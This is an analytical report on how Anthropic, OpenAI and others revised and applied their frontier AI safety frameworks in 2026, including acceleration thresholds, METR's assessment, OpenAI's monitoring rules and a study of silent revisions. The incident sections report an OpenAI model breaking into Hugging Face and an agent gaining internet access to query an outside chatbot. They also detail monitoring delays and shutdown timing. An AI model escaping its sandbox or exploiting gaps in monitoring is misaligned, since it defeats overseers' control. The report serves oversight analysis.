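The test requires the cause only to be plausible, which makes C easy to satisfy, but it requires the further acceleration to be likely. It also begins "if we determine", so the threshold is not met while the company is undecided. This reverses the burden of proof in the 2025 policy.

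The allowance of five times the cost is generous, which makes the threshold more cautious. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would still meet the threshold, although no company would save money by using them.

### Why twice nine is eighty-one

In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Eighteenfold growth would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate (log 18 ÷ log 9), or roughly 16 months' progress in 12.

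The same arithmetic shows why researchers' productivity is a very different measure from overall progress. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach the total of 81, which is three years of the old algorithmic progress (3<sup>3</sup>) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling overall progress takes a two- to threefold speed-up in algorithmic progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. The required increase grows as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models.

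Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' output would make algorithmic progress about 1.4 (√2) times as fast and overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Version 3.0 could therefore be read as requiring AI either to double researchers' output or to multiply it perhaps tenfold.

In a note of 8 July, the day version 3.4 took effect, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code was as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa tried showed that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. If Kwa was right, Anthropic would have passed its highest threshold by the summer under the productivity reading. Although this makes the April clarification look convenient,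 Anthropic had probably meant capabilities all along, since the thousandfold threshold of 2024 had also measured progress in effective compute.

### Three invented cases

Suppose that the normal rate, and the fastest the company has ever sustained without AI, is ninefold growth a year.

| Case | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI help raises growth to 81-fold, and the pace is still increasing | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
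| AI help doubles researchers' output, but growth rises only to about 14-fold | Crossed only on the productivity reading | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Growth would have slowed to threefold without AI, but AI help keeps it at ninefold | Crossed only on the productivity reading | Probably crossed | Not crossed |

All the versions give the same result in the first case, provided that AI is the cause. A company that reached 81-fold growth only by buying far more chips would not cross the threshold under any of them. Under version 3.4, the result also depends on the company's history. If the company had once achieved twelvefold growth over three generations without AI, it would now need 144-fold growth, so 81-fold would not be enough.

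Anthropic changed its mind about the third case. Threefold growth a year makes ninefold over two years, so AI has doubled the rate compared with a world without it. Version 3.1 used that comparison, so the case probably met its threshold, though someone still had to judge whether the trend could lead to greater acceleration. The case fails under version 3.4 for two reasons. Ninefold growth over two years is no faster than the old record, and a flat trend gives little reason to expect acceleration.

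Anthropic's decision is reasonable if the fear is an explosion in capabilities, because none is happening. But a company in this position would owe half its progress to AI. If a temporary problem, such as a chip shortage, caused the slowdown, progress could double soon after the problem ended. To catch this in time, Anthropic would have to rely on the word "expect" in its test and anticipate the increase.

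### New weapons

Anthropic similarly rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, in version 3.3, to "better track the threat model of concern". In version 3.0, the threshold had covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

Few people have the expertise to develop such a weapon, and Anthropic worries that AI could make that expertise more widely available. A model now crosses the threshold if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy the weapon. According to the footnotes, there might be hundreds of such specialists, and the team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes. The footnotes also set the baseline for comparison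 as a world with only the AI models of 2023. The damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

The new version requires a model to do more, since replacing a specialist is more than helping significantly, but the model can cross the threshold with a less destructive weapon. It is clearer about whom the model has to replace, but not obviously easier to test, because nobody can run the weapons programme and Anthropic had already struggled to tell whether a model could replace one of its own junior researchers.

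### METR looks inside

METR (2026) had already criticized how Anthropic measured its own acceleration. In May, it reviewed the section on automated research in the February Risk Report and found the evidence inadequate. The report relied on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before fully automating it. It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the report. It asked for more leading indicators, which would show acceleration before it appeared in finished models.

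METR then got much closer access to Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

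On 5 November, METR published its judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

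| METR's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in the index since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Result when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 percent |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a larger part late in 2025.

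A reader can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative because it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the researchers who saw everything found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

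### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't show whether a company has passed 2. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, reasoning that progress had roughly doubled and that METR attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and read only the redacted public version.

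A strict reading of the July test is less favourable to this conclusion. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). The actual rate, at 1.9 times the old one, is only about 1.6 times the rate without AI. To be double, with AI still causing 80 percent of the increase, it would have to reach nearly 2.7 times the old rate, which is just inside METR's interval. Cotra's summary of the test mentions only the other comparison, with the fastest earlier rate, on which Anthropic was much closer. Neither calculation is decisive, because AI may already have been helping before October 2025, in which case the old rate is too high a baseline and the true multiple is larger.

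The condition about the trend is just as uncertain. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz (2026) warned in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But by Cotra's own account, ideas get harder to find, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new rate, and the acceleration would fade if it didn't.

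On the same day, METR published a review of how Anthropic had handled this question in August. The public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

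"Less than two" is true of 1.97, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how close the company was to the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Any numerical threshold carries this risk, because reporting only which side a figure falls on leaves out the most useful information, which is how far the figure is from the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

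### Three filings in sixteen days

Anthropic made its declaration in the prospectus for its planned public share sale, which is an unusual place for one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. A prospectus has to warn investors about risks, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows one such warning through three drafts.

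On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also said that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. On 10 November it removed the sentence about current models and wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

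One day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the later statement, which concerns where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Letting expectations count makes sense because much of Anthropic's evidence, as the company acknowledged in the filing, comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score improves only after the company has done the research and trained the model, so a company that waits for the scores will act late. But outsiders can check an expectation even less easily than an observation. Anthropic did not identify the future models, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were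 among the material METR could not publish.

The declaration gives some support to Holden Karnofsky's argument for the 2026 rewrite, that a company finds it hard to admit crossing a threshold if the admission means a long pause. Once it no longer meant a pause, Anthropic made the admission in November, on uncertain evidence and without being forced to. But a company selling shares may also have an incentive to tell investors that its research is about to speed up, though a weaker one than the earlier incentive to deny crossing the threshold. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the 2 November filing, mentions the suspicion that such claims are partly promotion.

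### What follows from the declaration

A year earlier, the equivalent threshold would have required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security or hold back. The July policy only recommends that a developer show that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to steal its models, that no insider, including the chief executive, can misuse them, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

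In mid-October, about three weeks before the declaration, Anthropic still had not finished setting up central records of all critical AI development, one of the main safeguards it had planned for this threshold.

External review is the most definite consequence, but it is unclear whether the declaration triggers it. Anthropic is required to get a review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. In November it concluded that its newest released model had not met the threshold but that the company had, because of models that do not yet exist or that it has not named. A report on current models might therefore cover no highly capable model. The table of company plans lists external review at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere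 in the policy.

This seems to be a drafting oversight. In version 3.0, the threshold described what a model could do, so it made sense to attach the duty to a model. Since April the threshold has also described a rate of progress, but Anthropic did not adjust the duty. The company can avoid the problem by commissioning the review anyway, as it did for the research section in August. Under version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review and must approve the choice of reviewer.

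A full review would go beyond what METR has done. At least one reviewer would have to see each section of the report, with redactions only for legal reasons, and comment publicly on its reasoning and on whether the public redactions were justified. The reviewing organisation could not have a financial interest in Anthropic. In version 3.4, Anthropic allowed several reviewers to split the sections. It also narrowed the internal audience for the complete text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing the need to protect sensitive information as the company grows.

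The declaration also does not set a new deadline for publishing a risk analysis. The 30-day limit applies only to models Anthropic is already using internally, so it does not cover an expected model. The next full Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the last one. Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

Anthropic's promise to delay if it clearly leads the field could matter more. The promise also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the November determination partly meets that condition. But the promise applies only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. That is much harder to meet, because Anthropic would need to know what its rivals are about to build. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can pause even when these conditions are not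 met. The policy did not require the delay to its next training run that Anthropic announced at the end of November.

The wording may change again. In the 2 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it did not intend to let Claude design new frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, and that it was considering revising the policy to keep people in control of developing these models. On 12 November, Zinner found no version newer than the July text, so Anthropic had declared the threshold met under that text.

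## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the proposals for new limits, August to December 2026

OpenAI had to apply the top level of its framework three months before Anthropic's declaration. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

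### A halt without a standard

OpenAI cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests, which had shown "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity". It gave no scores and did not describe the tests, so outsiders could not judge how close Astra was to the threshold. The missing detail would matter more if OpenAI had declared the model safe, but it acted because it was unsure, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

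The same day, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and tested its safeguards more heavily. It also planned to have government agencies and a few safety organisations test the model.

OpenAI had to work out much of this at short notice because its framework gave little guidance. For the High cyber threshold, a table in the framework lists safeguards and refers to appendices on how to meet each standard. For the Critical threshold, the table only requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". The table doesn't describe that standard or refer to an appendix. Elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but critics had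 already complained that this phrase gave almost no guidance. For nearly 16 months, nobody outside OpenAI could tell what would allow development to resume after a halt at the Critical level, the highest in the framework.

Read literally, the framework ends the halt once OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, which takes much less time than building them. OpenAI described a milder response. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would "slow down" development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, but training and tests that met the new requirements could continue. OpenAI did not explain how it interpreted the halt. It may have regarded its new controls as the missing standard, in which case the halt was over almost as soon as it began, or it may have thought that no halt was due until it had established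 that Astra was Critical.

OpenAI probably did more than the exact wording required, since a significant amount of Astra work was still paused 11 days later. It was also acting on a promise it had left out of the document it designated as its framework under California law. This is some evidence that a voluntary commitment can affect what a company does, although OpenAI only partly paused the work, when most readers would have expected a halt.

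### The pause in August

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how they are graded. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns.

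The dates of the two-week pause don't fit well with the halt that the framework required. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense. If it was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, at least two days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but it also said that it had stopped some research immediately after the break-in and spent the following weeks writing stronger security requirements.

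The post also sets two 30-minute limits. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they cannot. Like the decision on Astra, this rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If both steps take the full time, the model could carry on for an hour.

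These limits apply to training and tests with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. The only addition to the monitoring that came from the Critical finding was to extend it to everything Astra did with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI wrote that it now needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The break-in shows why, because the framework reserved its strictest duties for Critical models, but the damage came from a model that OpenAI had not placed at that level, during a test inside the company. Astra was not involved. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表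 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI, which had earlier been unsure, said it now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI explained that this meant Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The framework's definition is stricter, since it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in critical systems and to work "without human intervention". OpenAI may only have wanted a simpler sentence, but a model that occasionally needs a person's help would fit its summary and not the framework's definition.

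Two days later, and 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and reported that the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. The 2025 version of the framework allows OpenAI to release a model rated Critical, the top level, if it judges the safeguards good enough.

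### September's incident and November's rules

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent working on a training task involving search gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours.

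The alert therefore came well inside OpenAI's 30-minute target. If the August rule applied, staff should then have dismissed the alarm or paused the work within half an hour, but they took two and a half hours to stop it. The August figures were useful here because they let outsiders see which part of the response was slow.

OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. The pause was not triggered by a capability level, since OpenAI had already found Astra to be Critical and released it, and made no new finding after that. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

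On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, whatever level the model had reached. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

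OpenAI described its new rules more fully on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The rules divide a model's life into three stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | The model's alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

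OpenAI requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how well it is aligned and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. The Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

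The stages correct a weakness in the levels, because a model keeps the same cyber rating of High or Critical even though it could do more harm in some settings than in others. During research, the model may not have finished its safety training, and it may work in much larger groups than any customer would use. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Once staff use the model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code.

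These rules would also have made February's argument over GPT-5.3-Codex largely unnecessary, because OpenAI now tests alignment before any such model leaves isolation, whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. But the company still decides what result is good enough, much as it decides whether a risk is "sufficiently" minimised.

OpenAI's *Control Room* contains the most exact figure from the autumn. It describes a central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops it if the system itself fails. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay exists because the software stores permissions briefly before checking them again, and that OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero. So the figure is how fast the system worked in November, not a calculation of how long a dangerous model could safely keep running.

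The figure also covers only the time after the decision to intervene, so it does not limit how long people take to decide. If people spent most of the two and a half hours in September deciding, a faster switch would have saved very little time.

### What came from the level

Few of OpenAI's new figures and rules came from its definition of Critical.

| Figure or rule | What determined it | Did it depend on the Critical finding? |
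|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Time needed to strengthen research security and monitoring | Partly |
| Largest run on hold | Lack of evidence about alignment | Partly |
| 30 minutes for an alert, and 30 to dismiss it | Design of the monitoring system | No |
| Strictest security for Astra, and monitoring of all its work with tools | The finding of 7 August | Yes |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | An incident and the repairs that followed | No |
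| 35 seconds to stop output | How long the software stores permissions | No |
| Reviews between three stages | Where people use the model | No |

The measures that came most directly from the level contain no numbers. This is unsurprising, since nobody can calculate how many minutes a monitor should have from a description of what a hacker could do with a model. A figure based on an incident or a working system also has the advantage that somebody knows it can be met. But it reflects the last failure, or what the engineers could manage that month, which may not be enough for the next model.

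The pauses also differ from the time limits in that OpenAI did not commit to their lengths in advance. As far as outsiders can tell, it stopped each time until it had finished certain work, then reported how long the pause had lasted, which was two weeks in August and 11 days in September. It would therefore be a mistake to remember "two weeks" as OpenAI's rule for a dangerous model.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

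On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits for the whole industry. They wanted AI developers to agree on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

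This is another if-then commitment, except that companies would share the thresholds. Sharing them would address the collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its main reason for weakening its own promises in February.

They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the same measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes limits that would be based only partly on perplexity.

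To calculate it, take a text that the model has not seen and note the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. Multiply these probabilities together, take the inverse of the result, and then take the *n*th root, where *n* is the number of words:

**Perplexity = (1 ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>))<sup>1/n</sup>**

Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, which is the model's score. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would score 2, and one that gave every word a probability of 1 would score 1. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would set a minimum score. For example, developers might agree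 not to train a model that scored below 3 until they had shown that certain safeguards worked.

Perplexity has some advantages over the thresholds in the frameworks. It is a single number, and testers can compute it without judging what "significantly help" means. It also improves whether a developer uses more compute, better data or better methods, while a limit on compute misses the last two. In this respect it resembles effective compute, which Anthropic had used to decide when to retest its models until it dropped the rule in February. Altman and Brockman would use a similar quantity to help decide whether a developer could go further, not just when it should run its tests.

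Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because models process text in pieces, which can be shorter than a word, and each developer divides text differently. If another model split the same three words into six pieces and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity per piece would be 2 (the sixth root of 64), although it had predicted the passage no better. Developers could avoid this problem by calculating the score per character. They would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had been trained on, because a model trained on it would predict it unusually well.

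Perplexity also doesn't measure a model "relative to people". Scores of 4 and 2 can rank two models, but no point on the scale corresponds to human intelligence, so someone would have to decide separately which score counts as too far above it. Altman and Brockman suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible starting point, but it is a general description like those already in the frameworks, and someone would still need to convert it into a score.

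They left that score blank. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also did not propose who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right for the proposal as it stood in November, because a company cannot break a limit that has no value. OpenAI had also left most of the numbers blank in its first scorecard in 2023. The criticism is too harsh if applied to evolving limits in general, because a limit that loosens only after a developer has proved its safeguards still constrains the developer until then.

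### What a perplexity limit would miss

Even if the text and the score were agreed, the limit would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity is best suited to a base model, which has mainly learned to predict text. Developers then train that model to reason at length, use tools and work on a task for days. Two companies could start from base models with the same perplexity and end up with one product that answers questions and another that can break into computer networks.

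Developers could also game the limit by making a model look less capable than it is, the opposite of the incentive with an ordinary benchmark. A developer could, for instance, leave text resembling the test out of the training data, so that the model predicted the test badly but kept most of its other abilities. This would be sandbagging by the developer rather than by the model.

A more serious problem is that the limit would probably push developers towards more reinforcement learning, because companies will put more money into other ways of improving a model if a rule limits one of them. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that much of the danger lies in those other methods. In August it paused reinforcement learning rather than the earlier stage that perplexity measures, and the run it held back was also reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit could have left both unrestricted.

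Developers could still use the number to pick out models that need closer examination, as Koessler and colleagues suggested doing with compute, and set the actual limits by testing what the finished models can do. That would bring back the difficulties of capability thresholds, and developers would also have to agree on the tests.

### Delays without a threshold

A developer can also slow down by choosing how long to wait, without a standard of measurement, an agreement or a finding about a model. For example, at the end of November Anthropic announced a delay to its next training run that its policy did not require.

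A date that follows from a risk level depends on when a model reaches that level, while a date chosen directly stays fixed. Suppose a framework requires two months of security work once a model reaches some threshold. If the model reaches it in March, the company waits until May. If the model reaches it in January, the wait begins in January, and if it never does, the company never waits. A company that simply decides to wait from March to May does so in all three cases. It may delay a harmless model unnecessarily. It may also resume before the safeguards for a dangerous model are ready, because the end date doesn't depend on whether the work is finished.

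On the other hand, anybody can see whether a company has kept to a date, provided that it discloses when training starts. Nobody first has to establish that a model has crossed a threshold, a step that Holden Karnofsky thought companies were under pressure to avoid. OpenAI's halt depended on a finding about Astra, and even after the finding it was unclear what the halt required. A fixed period is much clearer, and the company that chooses it knows roughly what it is giving up, whereas a company that promises to wait for adequate safeguards might have to wait for years.

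A company could combine the two by setting the same wait for every new model. The wait would then apply more often if progress sped up, as a duty in a framework does. But it would not get longer for a more dangerous model, and a wait long enough for a model much like the last one could be far too short for one that behaved in unfamiliar ways.

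## What systematic studies of the frameworks found

Famous revisions, such as Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, may not be typical. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute tried to count every change that mattered by comparing the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Only seven of the developers had published more than one version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. A commitment that went through two revisions counts twice.

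### Counting silent changes

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement that a company will or may do something. A change to a commitment is material if it alters any of six features: what the commitment covers, the threshold or event that triggers it, who has to act, how binding the wording is, what the company will disclose, and what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a phrase without changing its force is not.

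Zhu then counted a change as announced if someone reading only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, could tell that a commitment had changed and in which direction. Microsoft's changelog, for example, mentioned an adjustment to how often the company reviews its framework, but not that the interval had doubled from six months to twelve, so Zhu counted that change as partially announced. In 2025 OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a looser clause about outside testing. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so Zhu counted the change as silent.

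The silent revision rate has a strict form, which treats partial announcements as silent, and a lenient form, which does not:

**Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes**

**Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes**

Anthropic's small revision of April 2026, from version 3.0 to 3.1, came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. By Zhu's definition, no change in a redlined revision is silent, so both rates are zero. To see what the redline added, Zhu also assessed the revision without it, using only the two written accounts Anthropic had published alongside it.

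Of the 61 commitments, 56 had not materially changed, four were weaker and one was new. A reader of the written accounts would have learned of three of these five material changes. Anthropic mentioned a fourth, to how it uses internal feedback on its Risk Reports, but not which way this had changed. It did not mention the fifth, to the comparison that decides when a Risk Report has to cover an internal model. The strict rate counts both of these changes and is 40 percent, while the lenient rate counts only the fifth and is 20 percent. With only five changes, each one moves the rate by 20 points, so these percentages are weak evidence of Anthropic's usual practice.

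### What the count found

Companies published some account of the changes for eight of the twelve revisions, but xAI published none for its four. The eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which companies announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64 percent on a strict count, which includes the partially announced changes, and 30 percent on a lenient count, which excludes them.

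| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
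| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No account | No account | 65% |

Long explanations didn't do much to lower the rate of silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long, but 58 of the 86 material changes counted as silent on the strict reading, because the company explained its reasons at length and described the changes themselves in broad groups. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate, with a 358-word list of six items for version 3.1. Companies that listed more separate items generally had lower rates, although eight revisions are too few to be sure.

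Zhu therefore proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction, as well as the justification that California already requires. This seems sensible and easy to do, since a redline would provide most of the list. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, though not for the rewrite that became version 3.0.

Zhu's other main finding is that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings. Without those changes, the share is 70 percent. The 75 percent figure is easy to misread because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, just over half of all material changes made the frameworks stricter.

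Neither way of counting measures how important a commitment is. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added 26 commitments but removed the unilateral promise to pause, and a reader could reasonably think the removal mattered more than all the additions.

Companies also left weakenings unreported more often than strengthenings, 70 percent of the time against 52 percent on the strict reading. On the lenient reading the rates were about the same, at 33 and 30 percent. So companies mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as the subject of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make clear whether the commitment had become weaker or stronger. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write a changelog may be more interested in what they have added.

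### Thresholds and consequences

Zhu recorded 69 material changes to thresholds and testing triggers. Where the company had published an account of its changes, the account omitted 60 percent of these on the strict reading but only 18 percent on the lenient one, the lowest lenient rate of any category. Companies usually mentioned that something about their thresholds had changed, but often gave no further detail. Zhu also recorded 60 changes to what a company must do after a given result, for which the corresponding rates were 53 and 28 percent.

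| Revision | Before | After | Did the company announce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | AI progress speeds up, "e.g. 2x" the 2020–2024 rate | Speeds up from "historical rates" | Partly |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Full tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | Partly |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Tests every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | An impact assessment before launch and evaluations after it | Yes |
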